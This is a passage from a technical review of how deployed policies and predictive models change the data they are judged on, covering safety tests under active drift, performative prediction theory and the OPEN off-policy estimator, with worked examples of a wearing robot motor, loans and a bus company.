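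Frequent testing has another problem that even perfect forecasts wouldn't fix. Suppose the user could predict performance 100 days ahead, including the environment's full response to the policy, and ran the test every 100 days. At the first test, always running would correctly come out ahead, with 6.70 against 6.58. The second test would start with a more worn motor, and running would again be ahead by about 2%. After five correct approvals the robot would earn 3.01, compared with 6.07 if the baseline had stayed in service throughout. Each guarantee is relative to the baseline's future performance in an environment that earlier approvals have already damaged. The user could avoid this by comparing the candidate with how the baseline would have performed had it never left service, but as time passes the user has less and less data about the environment the baseline would have produced.

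### Which conditions of the guarantee fail

Chandak and colleagues need two conditions for their proof of SPIN's confidence intervals, and active drift breaks both.

One assumption behind the forecasts is that the recorded episodes are independent. In the robot's case, chance events on one day affect every later day. If the baseline happens to run 110 times in the first 1,000 days instead of 100, the motor's condition is 0.803 instead of 0.819, and all later rewards are lower. The errors around the trend are therefore correlated, and an interval computed as if they were independent will usually be too narrow. The effect is small in this example, since chance variation in the number of runs typically changes the condition by about 2%.

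The failure of the other condition, that one trend for each policy covers both past and future, harms the forecasts much more. The policy of always running has no such trend. Its performance falls by 0.02% a day up to day 1,000, because the baseline is in service. After that, it falls by 0.02% a day if the baseline stays and by 0.2% a day if the robot always runs, so no single curve can fit both futures.

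The goodness-of-fit tests that Chandak and colleagues recommend won't reveal the problem, because they use past episodes, where a smooth curve perfectly fits the performance of always running. That performance departs from the curve only after the user deploys the policy.

Work after 2020 has the same limitation. Shimizu and colleagues borrow data from similar past days, but those days were all recorded under the old policy, so data from a busy Saturday still reflects the old recommender. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* restricts its method to passive drift by design, using forecasting models to correct unknown offsets in what the system observes.

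### Treating the whole history as one process

One reply is that the response gap comes from cutting time into episodes. If the state includes the motor's condition, the robot's working life is one long process with fixed rules, and wear is an effect of running it. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describes deployment as this kind of process, in which each history creates a new environment for later interactions and the policy affects which histories occur.

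Describing the problem as one long process is accurate, and a learner that knew the rules of that process would evaluate running correctly. The difficulty is estimating those rules from one history. To apply ordinary importance weighting to "run every day for 500 days", the user needs a record of 500 consecutive running days. The baseline produces such a record with probability $10^{-500}$, and if one occurred, its weight would be $10^{500}$.

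Some estimators for endless processes avoid such weights by using how often each state occurs in the long run. Chandak and colleagues note that these methods require the learner to see the true state and the records to come from the process after it has settled into its long-run pattern. The robot meets neither requirement, because it has no gauge for its motor's condition and that condition only goes down. The records also cover only conditions from 1 to 0.819, while always running will take the motor down to 0.301.

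The usual measure for processes with no end, the average reward over an unlimited future, also fails for the robot. Under any policy where the robot keeps running, even occasionally, the motor's condition eventually approaches zero. The long-run average reward is therefore zero for both the baseline and always running, and it is the same whether a policy ruins the motor in two years or over decades.

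The reply does work when the long process can be repeated. A factory with a thousand identical robots could run some of them every day from new and compare their whole working lives. The same is possible with many patients going through the same course of treatment. Each episode is then a whole life or a whole course, so the fixed-environment test applies, but the user has to wait for the episodes to finish. A health service offers no such repetition because nobody can rerun its past years.

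With only one history, the user needs an assumption that lets experience in one condition substitute for experience in another. For the robot, it would be enough to assume that each run reduces performance by the same fraction whether the motor is new or old. OPEN, the estimator Chandak and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes an assumption of this kind.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have run a forecast-based safety test under active drift and counted how often it deployed a worse policy. The case against using SPIN under active drift is based on the argument above and on measurements of forecasting error. Some path-planning experiments are similar, because they measured how often a stated confidence level held after a policy changed its surroundings.

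Chandak and colleagues measured forecasting error on three simulated systems whose condition depends on past actions. The systems were the walking and running robot, a car that loses engine power in proportion to how fast it drives, and a fleet of air ambulances that respond more slowly the more often dispatchers use them. The ambulance system also had passive drift, because the rate of urgent calls rose and fell. For each system, they collected 2,000 episodes with one policy, then used each method to predict how a different policy would perform over the next 200. To find the new policy's true performance, they copied the simulator and ran the policy forward 30 times.

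Prognosticator, the forecasting method for passive drift, tracked the changes better than an estimator that ignored drift, but it did poorly compared with OPEN, which accounts for the environment's response to the policy. Ignoring that response can explain only part of Prognosticator's error, because the method also did worse than OPEN when the drift was purely passive. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the wave-shaped curves it fits, which extrapolate badly.

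The clearest evidence is a single run of the robot simulation, in which the new policy runs more often than the one that collected the data. The new policy's performance declined slowly over the 2,000 recorded episodes, then faster after it was deployed. This faster decline is the response gap, which the simulation was designed to produce, so the run confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

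The path-planning experiments use conformal prediction, which turns a forecast into a region with a stated chance of containing the outcome. To protect a pedestrian, for example, one records many walking paths, measures how far each strayed from its forecast, and sets a margin wide enough to cover 90% of those errors. A car that stays outside the margin is safe with about 90% probability, as long as future pedestrians behave like the recorded ones. But they may behave differently if the margin changes how the car drives and they react to the car.

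*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who veers away from a car, and uses a forecast that deliberately ignores the veering. A margin calibrated once, on pedestrians who weren't reacting to any car, was about 0.54 wide. It should have contained 90% of paths but contained almost none. The margin that worked in the same simulation was about 0.78.

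Recalibrating after every policy update, using 1,000 paths recorded under the policy just replaced, did not stop coverage from again dropping to almost zero in the early updates. Coverage recovered once the margin, and with it the policy, stopped changing. This fits the robot example, where the forecast was right for the policy that had collected the data. However, a path outside the margin doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because this pedestrian moves away from the car.

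In a second simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues flew a drone among five others, and recalibrating without allowing for the response caused no such collapse. None of the methods led to a collision. Their explanation is that the other drones had learned to fly among craft that avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's policy barely affected them. The response gap can thus be close to zero even when agents interact heavily, so one can't infer its size from the fact that they respond to each other.

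Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found errors in both directions with simulated vehicles that plan paths around each other. They calibrated the margins once, on 1,000 recorded interactions in which no vehicle was using margins. When one of two vehicles then used the margins, the other's position fell outside them 0.3% of the time, although the calibration allowed 15%, so the margins were far wider than necessary. There were no collisions, but in 9.5% of trials the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds, and some of these trials ended in deadlock.

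When all three vehicles used margins, positions fell outside the margins 40.4% of the time, although the stated confidence level allowed only 10%. The margins still prevented most collisions, which occurred in 2.3% of trials, compared with 35% when no vehicle used margins.

The two set-ups differ in both the number of vehicles and the number that used margins, so the experiments don't show which difference reversed the error. The calibration data came from before any vehicle changed its behaviour, so nobody could have used them to predict the direction of the error.

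## 2020 to 2026: performative prediction, where a model changes the data it is judged on

The worn motor, the veering pedestrian and the drones were all simulated. Evidence from systems that people use comes mostly from prediction, where a model forecasts crime, clicks or loan defaults and somebody acts on the forecast. Since 2020, researchers have built a theory of such models, called performative prediction. It explains when repeated retraining reaches a stable model, and why that model can still perform poorly.

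### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols add new records from the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

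Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but in the model B's share rises to 100%. When patrols are split evenly, B produces 52.4% of the new records. When B gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and when it gets 90%, it produces 90.8%. B's share of new records stays higher than its share of patrols, so the records keep shifting patrols towards B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a level that depends on the initial records and on chance.

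Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. By those estimates the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the urn model it received all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police were using, and its split of patrols between the areas varied widely from one simulated year to another.

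Their remedy is to discard records in proportion to how often patrols visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. Like importance weighting, which has roughly the same effect, this works because patrols in the model affect which crimes are recorded but not how many occur. If patrols also deterred crime, reweighting would recover only the crime rate under the old patrols. The simulations also assume that officers find crime at its true rate, which real officers may not do.

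### A measurement in web search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how people respond to a real system by giving 85 volunteers a browser extension that modified their search results. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or altered it, for instance by swapping the first two results. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all of them on Google.

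Google's first result drew 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and about 16% when it was two places down. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain.

Under every order the researchers tried, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. A ranking system that learns from clicks will therefore collect data that supports almost any order it already uses, which is why they describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Google's own order seemed better than the others, because its preferred result drew more clicks in first place than its rivals did there. The researchers could see this only by swapping results at random, since under a single order each result always appears in the same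 position.

The experiment measured an immediate response. Its analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next one, so the effect would disappear as soon as the old order returned. The experiment gives no evidence about lasting changes, such as users losing the habit of scrolling down.

### Risk on the data a model induces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) put these cases in a common framework. It defines a prediction as performative if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges her more interest, and the extra cost makes her more likely to default.

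Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model. Deploying the model produces data drawn from a distribution $D(\theta)$, and $D$ is called the distribution map. In ordinary machine learning $D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$, so low values are good. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

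$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. A passive forecast scores a new model $\theta'$ on the old model's data, $D(\theta)$, and the response gap comes from the difference between $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$.

Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{S})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

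The *performatively stable* model $\theta_S$ is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The *performatively optimal* model $\theta_O$ has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would produce if deployed.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same setup could describe a loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of risky borrowers and 30% of safe borrowers would default if the bank treated everyone alike. The model predicts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for risky borrowers and $0.5-\theta$ for safe ones. The bank uses these predictions to set interest rates, which changes the true default rates to $0.7+0.25\theta$ and $0.3-0.25\theta$. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

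| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted default rate, risky borrowers | Actual rate once deployed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.200 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the untouched rates are $0.5\pm\mu$ and the response has strength $\varepsilon$, the stable model is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In this example, $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$.

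The stable model predicts the default rate exactly. The optimal model is off by 10 points but still has the smaller error, because its extreme predictions push default rates away from 50%, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to guess. It reduces its error by making more of the risky borrowers default. "Optimal" means only that the model minimizes the loss, so a bank that wanted fewer defaults would have to include defaults in the loss.

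### When repeated retraining converges

Most operators respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect data, find the model that performs best on those data and deploy it. In the loan example, each round turns $\theta$ into $0.2+0.25\theta$. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and 0.2656, approaching the stable value of 0.2667. Each round reduces the distance to the stable value to a quarter of what it was.

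Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the data respond weakly enough. Their main condition is called sensitivity. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for every pair of models. $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the loan example, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 changes the outcome for 2.5% of borrowers, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.25.

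The loss must also be strongly convex in $\theta$, meaning that it curves upwards with a curvature of at least $\kappa$. It must be smooth, meaning that its slope in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

To see why retraining then settles, take two models a distance $r$ apart and retrain from each:

1. The two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon r$.
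2. The slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$ at any point.
3. The lowest point of each loss is where its slope is zero. Since the slope rises by at least $\kappa$ per unit of $\theta$, a difference of $\beta\varepsilon r$ in slope can move the lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\kappa$.

One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\kappa$. If $\rho<1$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. With $\rho=0.5$, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold, and with $\rho=0.9$ the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

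Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Any rule that triggers action at a threshold can behave like this. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin data, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold. No finite $\varepsilon$ describes a jump, because a tiny change in the model moves some students across the threshold and changes their outcomes by a large amount.

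Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss has no curvature, however weakly the data respond to the deployed model. For example, suppose deploying the parameter $\theta$ produces the data value $\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is that value times the new parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever.

Retraining in small steps doesn't relax the condition. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studied gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of data, and proved that $\rho=1$ is the dividing line there too. Its example is a travel-time forecast, where predicting a quick trip draws more drivers and slows the road. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in good weather, rain adds 10, and drivers' reactions cancel a quarter of any predicted delay. The stable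 forecast for a rainy day is then 38 minutes, which is how long the trip takes. In this example the stable forecast is also the optimal one.

### Retraining can settle on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\kappa$ apart, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that $L$ can be so large that the bound covers every possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining ends near the best one. They give an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

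An invented bus company can illustrate their abstract example. The company chooses a service level $\theta$ between 0 and 1. More frequent buses attract more riders, with $z=0.75\theta$ riders per bus. Profit is $\theta z-\theta^2/2$, where the last term is the cost of the service, and the loss is negative profit. Each year the company treats the current $z$ as given and picks the level that maximises profit, $\theta'=z$.

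| Year | Service level | Actual profit | Predicted profit of next year's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Every cut looks like an improvement when judged on current ridership, but lowers profit. Service and profit both shrink to zero, which is the only stable point and the worst possible result. The company could have kept earning 0.250 by changing nothing.

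All the conditions for convergence hold here, with $\rho=0.75$. In Miller and colleagues' version of the example, whenever $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 1, the response is weak enough for retraining to converge but strong enough to make the stable point the worst one.

The robot that keeps being approved for running is in the same position, with motor wear in place of lost riders.

Checking the predictions after deployment doesn't reveal the problem either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a model can be perfectly calibrated to the outcomes it produces, for every group and every level of prediction, and still have the highest possible performative risk. In an invented example, an event happens half the time when the forecast is 50% and always when the forecast is 100%. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, while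 the 100% forecast is always right.

To find the optimal model, an operator has to learn how the data respond to the model it deploys. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map from the data that several different models produce, then choosing the model that would do best according to that estimate. The bus company could do this after two years, by noticing that riders per bus fell in proportion to service. The estimate depends on assuming the right form for the response, and collecting the data means deploying models that may be worse than the current one. Miller and colleagues also identify conditions under which the performative risk has a single minimum, which standard search methods can find. One set of conditions requires $\rho<0.5$. Another allows strong responses, provided the model shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters.

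### When the data remember earlier models

In the framework so far, the data depend only on the model now in service, so it cannot describe a worn motor or people who have changed their habits. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition rule:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t)$$

The data distribution in round $t$ depends on the model deployed in that round and on the previous distribution, $d_{t-1}$, so every earlier model can affect the current data. In one example, only a fixed fraction of the population adapts to the new model each round, so the influence of an old model fades gradually. In another, some groups of loan applicants learn about a new credit model several rounds later than others.

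A stable outcome is now a pair, consisting of a model and a data distribution. The distribution must stay the same while the model remains in service, and the model must be the best one for it. Brown and colleagues assume that a change in either the previous data or the model moves the new data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. Retraining then converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\kappa}\right) < 1$$

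This is stricter than $\varepsilon\beta/\kappa<1$, because the influence of past data adds to that of the new model. In one of their test cases, the outcome is a single number, the loss is the squared error and $\beta=\kappa$, so retraining sets the new model equal to the last outcome. With $\varepsilon=0.6$ and no memory, the next outcome is $1+0.6\theta$, where $\theta$ is the current model, and the models go 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and on towards 2.5. With memory, the next outcome is $1+0.6d+0.6\theta$, where $d$ is the last outcome, and the models go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit. An operator who measured only the response to the newest model would wrongly expect retraining to converge.

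A developer can also leave each model in place until the data stop changing, and only then retrain. In Brown and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, with three groups that reacted at different speeds, this took fewer rounds of retraining when the response was weak or moderate, but more time overall.

The theory requires $\varepsilon<1$, which means that if any one model stays deployed, the data approach a state that depends only on that model. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model by its loss in that final state, ignoring losses along the way. Motor wear fits the form of their transition rule but violates the condition, because under a policy of always walking, a worn motor stays worn and a good one stays good. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats the version with memory as a Markov decision process in which the current data distribution is the state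 and deploying a model is the action. That view leads to performative reinforcement learning, where the deployed object is itself a policy.

### Stability without a sensitivity condition

For most of this period, proofs of stability assumed that the data responded weakly and smoothly to the deployed model. In 2026 Farina and Perdomo removed this assumption by letting the operator choose at random among several models.

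Their result uses no-regret algorithms, a standard idea from online learning. An online learning algorithm picks a model each round, then sees the data and its loss. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the data are. Retraining on all past data, rather than only on the latest round, is no-regret if the loss is sufficiently curved.

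Suppose an online learning algorithm with a regret bound runs for $T$ rounds, and each later decision uses one of its $T$ models, drawn at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable to within the regret divided by $T$, meaning that no single model would do better by more than that on the data the mixture produces. In round $t$ the data come from $D(\theta_t)$, so the pooled data from all the rounds are a sample of what the mixture produces. The regret bound limits how far any fixed model can beat the deployed ones on those data, and sampling errors cancel on average. The bound holds even when an adversary picks the data after seeing the model, so the result holds however people respond.

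The cut-off example shows what randomising does. Suppose the first model is 0, and the operator always retrains on the average of all past outcomes. If a model of exactly 0.5 produces the outcome 1, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. Models just above 0.5 produce the outcome 0. Neither a model at 0.5 nor one just above it is stable alone, but an equal mixture of the two produces half ones and half zeros, for which 0.5 is the best prediction. In this case the mixture also approaches the optimal model.

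Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) that, once $\rho$ is clearly above 1, the task is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. Researchers know of no fast method for finding such an equilibrium.

The mixture can require many deployments. For losses with little curvature, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ deployments, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of a million. A large platform might manage a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to about $d\log(1/\text{error})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With ten parameters that is roughly 70 deployments, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The paper also shows that when $\rho\le1$ the average of the models in its mixture is itself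 a stable model, so the operator can stop randomising.

Farina and Perdomo extend the no-regret result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, again with no assumption about the response. Their guarantee compares the sequence of deployed models with any fixed model *on the data that the sequence produced*. Always running would meet this guarantee, since it earns more than walking in every condition the motor goes through. They acknowledge that stable solutions can still have the highest possible risk, and they leave open when stable and optimal solutions coincide.

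### No guarantee for the next deployment

The convergence theorems describe where a long series of deployments ends up, and they include no baseline that the next deployment must match. Perdomo and colleagues give a finite-data version that holds with a stated probability, but it guarantees only that the model will eventually be close to the stable one, which is true of the bus company's model even though the company's profit falls every year.

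The mixtures can also perform badly before they reach stability. In the cut-off example, the first two models, 0 and 1, are wrong every time, with a squared error of 1 compared with 0.25 for a model at 0.5. The theorem still holds because two bad rounds hardly affect an average over thousands, but in a hospital those rounds would affect patients' care.

The sensitivity condition could support a safety test because it limits the response gap. If the data move by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ and the new model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit the data move, then its true loss exceeds its predicted loss by at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. For the bus company's first cut, from 1 to 0.75, $L$ is 0.75 and the limit is $0.75\times0.75\times0.25=0.141$. The cut is predicted to earn 0.281 but could earn as little as 0.141, less than the current 0.250, so a cautious company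 would keep its service. In this example the cut would earn exactly 0.141.

The calculation needs a value for $\varepsilon$, and an operator who has deployed only one model has no data to estimate it. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition rule exists, or to measure how sensitive it is. If people respond to cut-offs, $\varepsilon$ may have no finite value. Farina and Perdomo do not need $\varepsilon$, but without it or some other assumption about the response, there is no limit on how far the next model could fall short of its forecast.

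## 2022: estimating performance under the change a policy would cause

An operator who has deployed only one fixed model has no data on how strongly the model changes its environment. A policy that sometimes acts at random produces more useful data. For example, if a robot runs on a randomly chosen one in ten days and walks on the rest, comparing the motor on days after a run with days after a walk shows how running affects it.

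Chandak and colleagues presented OPEN ("off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains") at NeurIPS in 2022. It uses such differences to estimate how a candidate $\pi$ would perform over the next $L$ episodes if $\pi$ were in service the whole time. OPEN needs only the recorded observations, actions, action probabilities and rewards, so nobody has to measure the motor's condition.

### A fixed rule for how performance changes

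No method can forecast arbitrary change, so OPEN also rests on an assumption. Performance may change from one episode to the next, but the rule by which it changes has to stay the same. Let $\pi'$ be the policy in service during episode $i$, which may or may not be $\pi$. For every environment $m$ in which $\pi$ has performance $j$, Chandak and colleagues assume

$$\Pr(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y \mid M_i=m;\ \pi') = \Pr(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y \mid J_i(\pi)=j;\ \pi')$$

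The environment doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the probability distribution of $\pi$'s performance in the next episode depends only on its current performance and the currently deployed policy. This dependence is the same in every episode.

The robot satisfies this exactly. Always running earns 10 times the motor's condition, so if it would earn 9 today, the condition must be 0.9. Always running would then earn 9 tomorrow if the robot walks today, and about 8.98 if the robot runs today. These amounts are the same whether today is day 10 or day 1,000.

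The assumption covers every kind of drift in the earlier sections. Suppose the policy of always running would earn $x$ today. The table gives its expected performance tomorrow, depending on which policy is in service today. Corrosion, where it occurs, reduces performance by 0.1% a day, and each run reduces it by 0.2%.

| Environment | Always walking in service | Baseline in service | Always running in service |
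|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Passive drift (corrosion) | $0.999x$ | $0.999x$ | $0.999x$ |
| Active drift (wear) | $x$ | $0.9998x$ | $0.998x$ |
| Hybrid drift (both) | $0.999x$ | $0.9988x$ | $0.997x$ |

In a fixed environment, a policy's performance stays constant. Under passive drift it changes over time, but which policy is deployed doesn't affect that change, so the entries in that row are equal.

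The policy of always running violated the assumption behind SPIN, the earlier safety test. Its performance declines slowly while the baseline is deployed and faster once the policy itself is deployed, and no single curve fits both declines. The active row of the table contains both rates, so a single rule covers them.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, Chandak (2022) considers applying the rule to something other than performance. The rule could describe the whole environment, which is usually impractical to recover, or a hidden quantity such as the motor's condition. The operator would have to infer that condition from the records, which is often impossible without further assumptions, and learn how it affects each policy's reward, so a rule for it is harder to use even though it may seem more natural. Performance is a single number, and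 it is the one the operator wants to predict.

A policy's current performance is not always enough to predict its next performance. If performance rises and falls in a wave, a value of 0.5 on the way up and a value of 0.5 on the way down are followed by different values. The last two values are enough to predict the next one in this case. For the wave $\sin(i)$, the next value is always about $1.08$ times the current one minus the one before. OPEN therefore has a version that uses the last $p$ values, and the experiments used that version.

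### Two corrections for the old policy

The operator wants to know how the performance of $\pi$ changes from day to day while $\pi$ is deployed, but $b$, the policy that collected the data, caused the changes in the records. If the robot mostly ran during data collection, the estimated performance of walking falls too, although walking does not damage the robot.

Chandak and colleagues correct for this by using the importance weights twice:

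$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid J_i(\pi)=j\big] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[w_i\, \hat J_{i+1}(\pi) \mid M_i=m\big]$$

The left side is the expected performance of $\pi$ tomorrow if $\pi$ is deployed today. An operator can estimate the right side by averaging over the records. $\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$ is the usual estimate $w_{i+1}G_{i+1}$, where $w_{i+1}$ corrects for $b$ choosing tomorrow's actions. The extra weight $w_i$ corrects for $b$ choosing today's actions, and so for their effect on tomorrow's environment.

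Suppose the motor is new, the baseline runs the robot on 10% of days, and the candidate runs it every day. With only $w_{i+1}$, the estimate for tomorrow averages $10\times(0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.998)=9.998$, which is the performance of running after a typical baseline day. With both weights, only pairs of days when the robot ran on both contribute. These are 1% of all pairs, each has a combined weight of $10\times 10=100$, and the reward on the later day is 9.98. The average is therefore $0.01\times 100\times 9.98=9.98$, the correct performance after a day of running.

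The proof follows the chain of events from one episode to the next:

1. Start from a given environment $M_i$. What $\pi$ earns tomorrow depends on today's record $H_i$, on tomorrow's environment $M_{i+1}$ and on tomorrow's record $H_{i+1}$.
2. The choice of policy changes only the probabilities of the two records. Once today's record is given, the rule $T$ fixes the probability of each possible next environment, whichever policy produced the record. The motor wears in the same way after a run, whether the robot was following $b$ or $\pi$.
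3. The probability of a record under $\pi$ is $w$ times its probability under $b$, because the environment's own probabilities appear in both and cancel. Switching from $\pi$ to $b$ therefore brings in $w_i$ for today's record and $w_{i+1}$ for tomorrow's.
4. The expected performance of $\pi$ tomorrow, given $M_i$, is thus the average of $w_i w_{i+1} G_{i+1}$ under $b$, which is the average of $w_i \hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$.
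5. The fixed-rule assumption replaces "given this environment" with "given this performance of $\pi$".

Only the last step uses the new assumption. The third step needs $b$ to take, at least sometimes, every action that $\pi$ might take.

If the operator knows that the drift is passive, $w_i$ is unnecessary, and dropping it makes the estimate less noisy. If $\pi$ itself collected the data, all the weights equal 1.

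OPEN then applies the rule repeatedly to forecast further ahead. After 1,000 days under the baseline, always running would earn 8.19. Multiplying by 0.998 once for each of the next 500 days gives 3.01, which is what a robot that runs every day would earn. Without the extra weight, the daily factor is 0.9998, which gives the passive forecast of 7.41.

### The price in data

An always-running candidate can learn only from consecutive running days. With a baseline that runs on 10% of days, 2,000 episodes contain about 20 such pairs. A baseline that runs more often supplies more of them, but it also wears out the motor:

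| Baseline's share of running days | Useful pairs in 2,000 days | Motor condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 20 | 0.67 |
| 30% | about 180 | 0.30 |
| 50% | about 500 | 0.14 |

OPEN allows the data-collecting policy to change from one episode to the next, so a more efficient plan is possible. A robot that runs for 21 days in a row supplies 20 pairs, each with a weight of 1, and its motor loses about 4% of its condition. But this is a short trial of the candidate policy, and hospitals use off-policy evaluation to avoid such trials.

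Twenty pairs would be enough if rewards were exact. But if each day's reward also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 next-day rewards has a standard error of about 0.22, or 2.2% of a reward of 10. That is about eleven times the 0.2% wear caused by a single run. Slow active drift is therefore hard to see from one day to the next, even though it removes most of the robot's earnings over 500 days.

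Longer episodes can make the weights much larger. In the experiment with a simulated car that has to get up a hill, an episode had up to 30 decisions. Chandak and colleagues collected the data with a policy that followed the candidate half the time and acted at random the other half. This keeps the ratio for each decision below 2, but over 30 decisions the weight can still reach about a billion, and the weight for a pair of episodes can reach the square of that.

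The formula also assumes that today's actions directly affect tomorrow's environment, and that earlier actions matter only through their effect on today's environment. If actions from several past episodes had direct effects, the estimate would need a weight for each of those episodes. With direct effects from two past days, the estimate for the always-running candidate could use only stretches of three consecutive days of running, and 2,000 episodes would contain about two such stretches.

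### Why plain regression shrinks the trend

In the rule's simplest form, the expected performance tomorrow is $\theta$ times the performance today, and the operator has to estimate $\theta$ for the candidate. The natural approach is to regress tomorrow's performance estimate on today's by least squares. Noise in tomorrow's estimate makes the fitted $\theta$ less precise, but noise in today's estimate biases it.

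Suppose a policy's true performance is 10 every day, so that $\theta$ should be 1. Each day's estimate is independently 0 or 20 with equal chance. Least squares without a constant term divides the average product of today's and tomorrow's estimates by the average square of today's estimate. The average product is $10\times 10=100$, and the average square is 200, half of it from noise. The fitted $\theta$ is therefore 0.5, and recording more days does not correct it. The forecast falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5, although the policy's true performance stays at 10.

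In general, the regression gives $\theta$ multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{signal}+\text{noise}}$$

where the signal is the average square of the true performance and the noise is the average variance of the estimates. Importance-weighted estimates are extremely noisy, so the trend can almost vanish.

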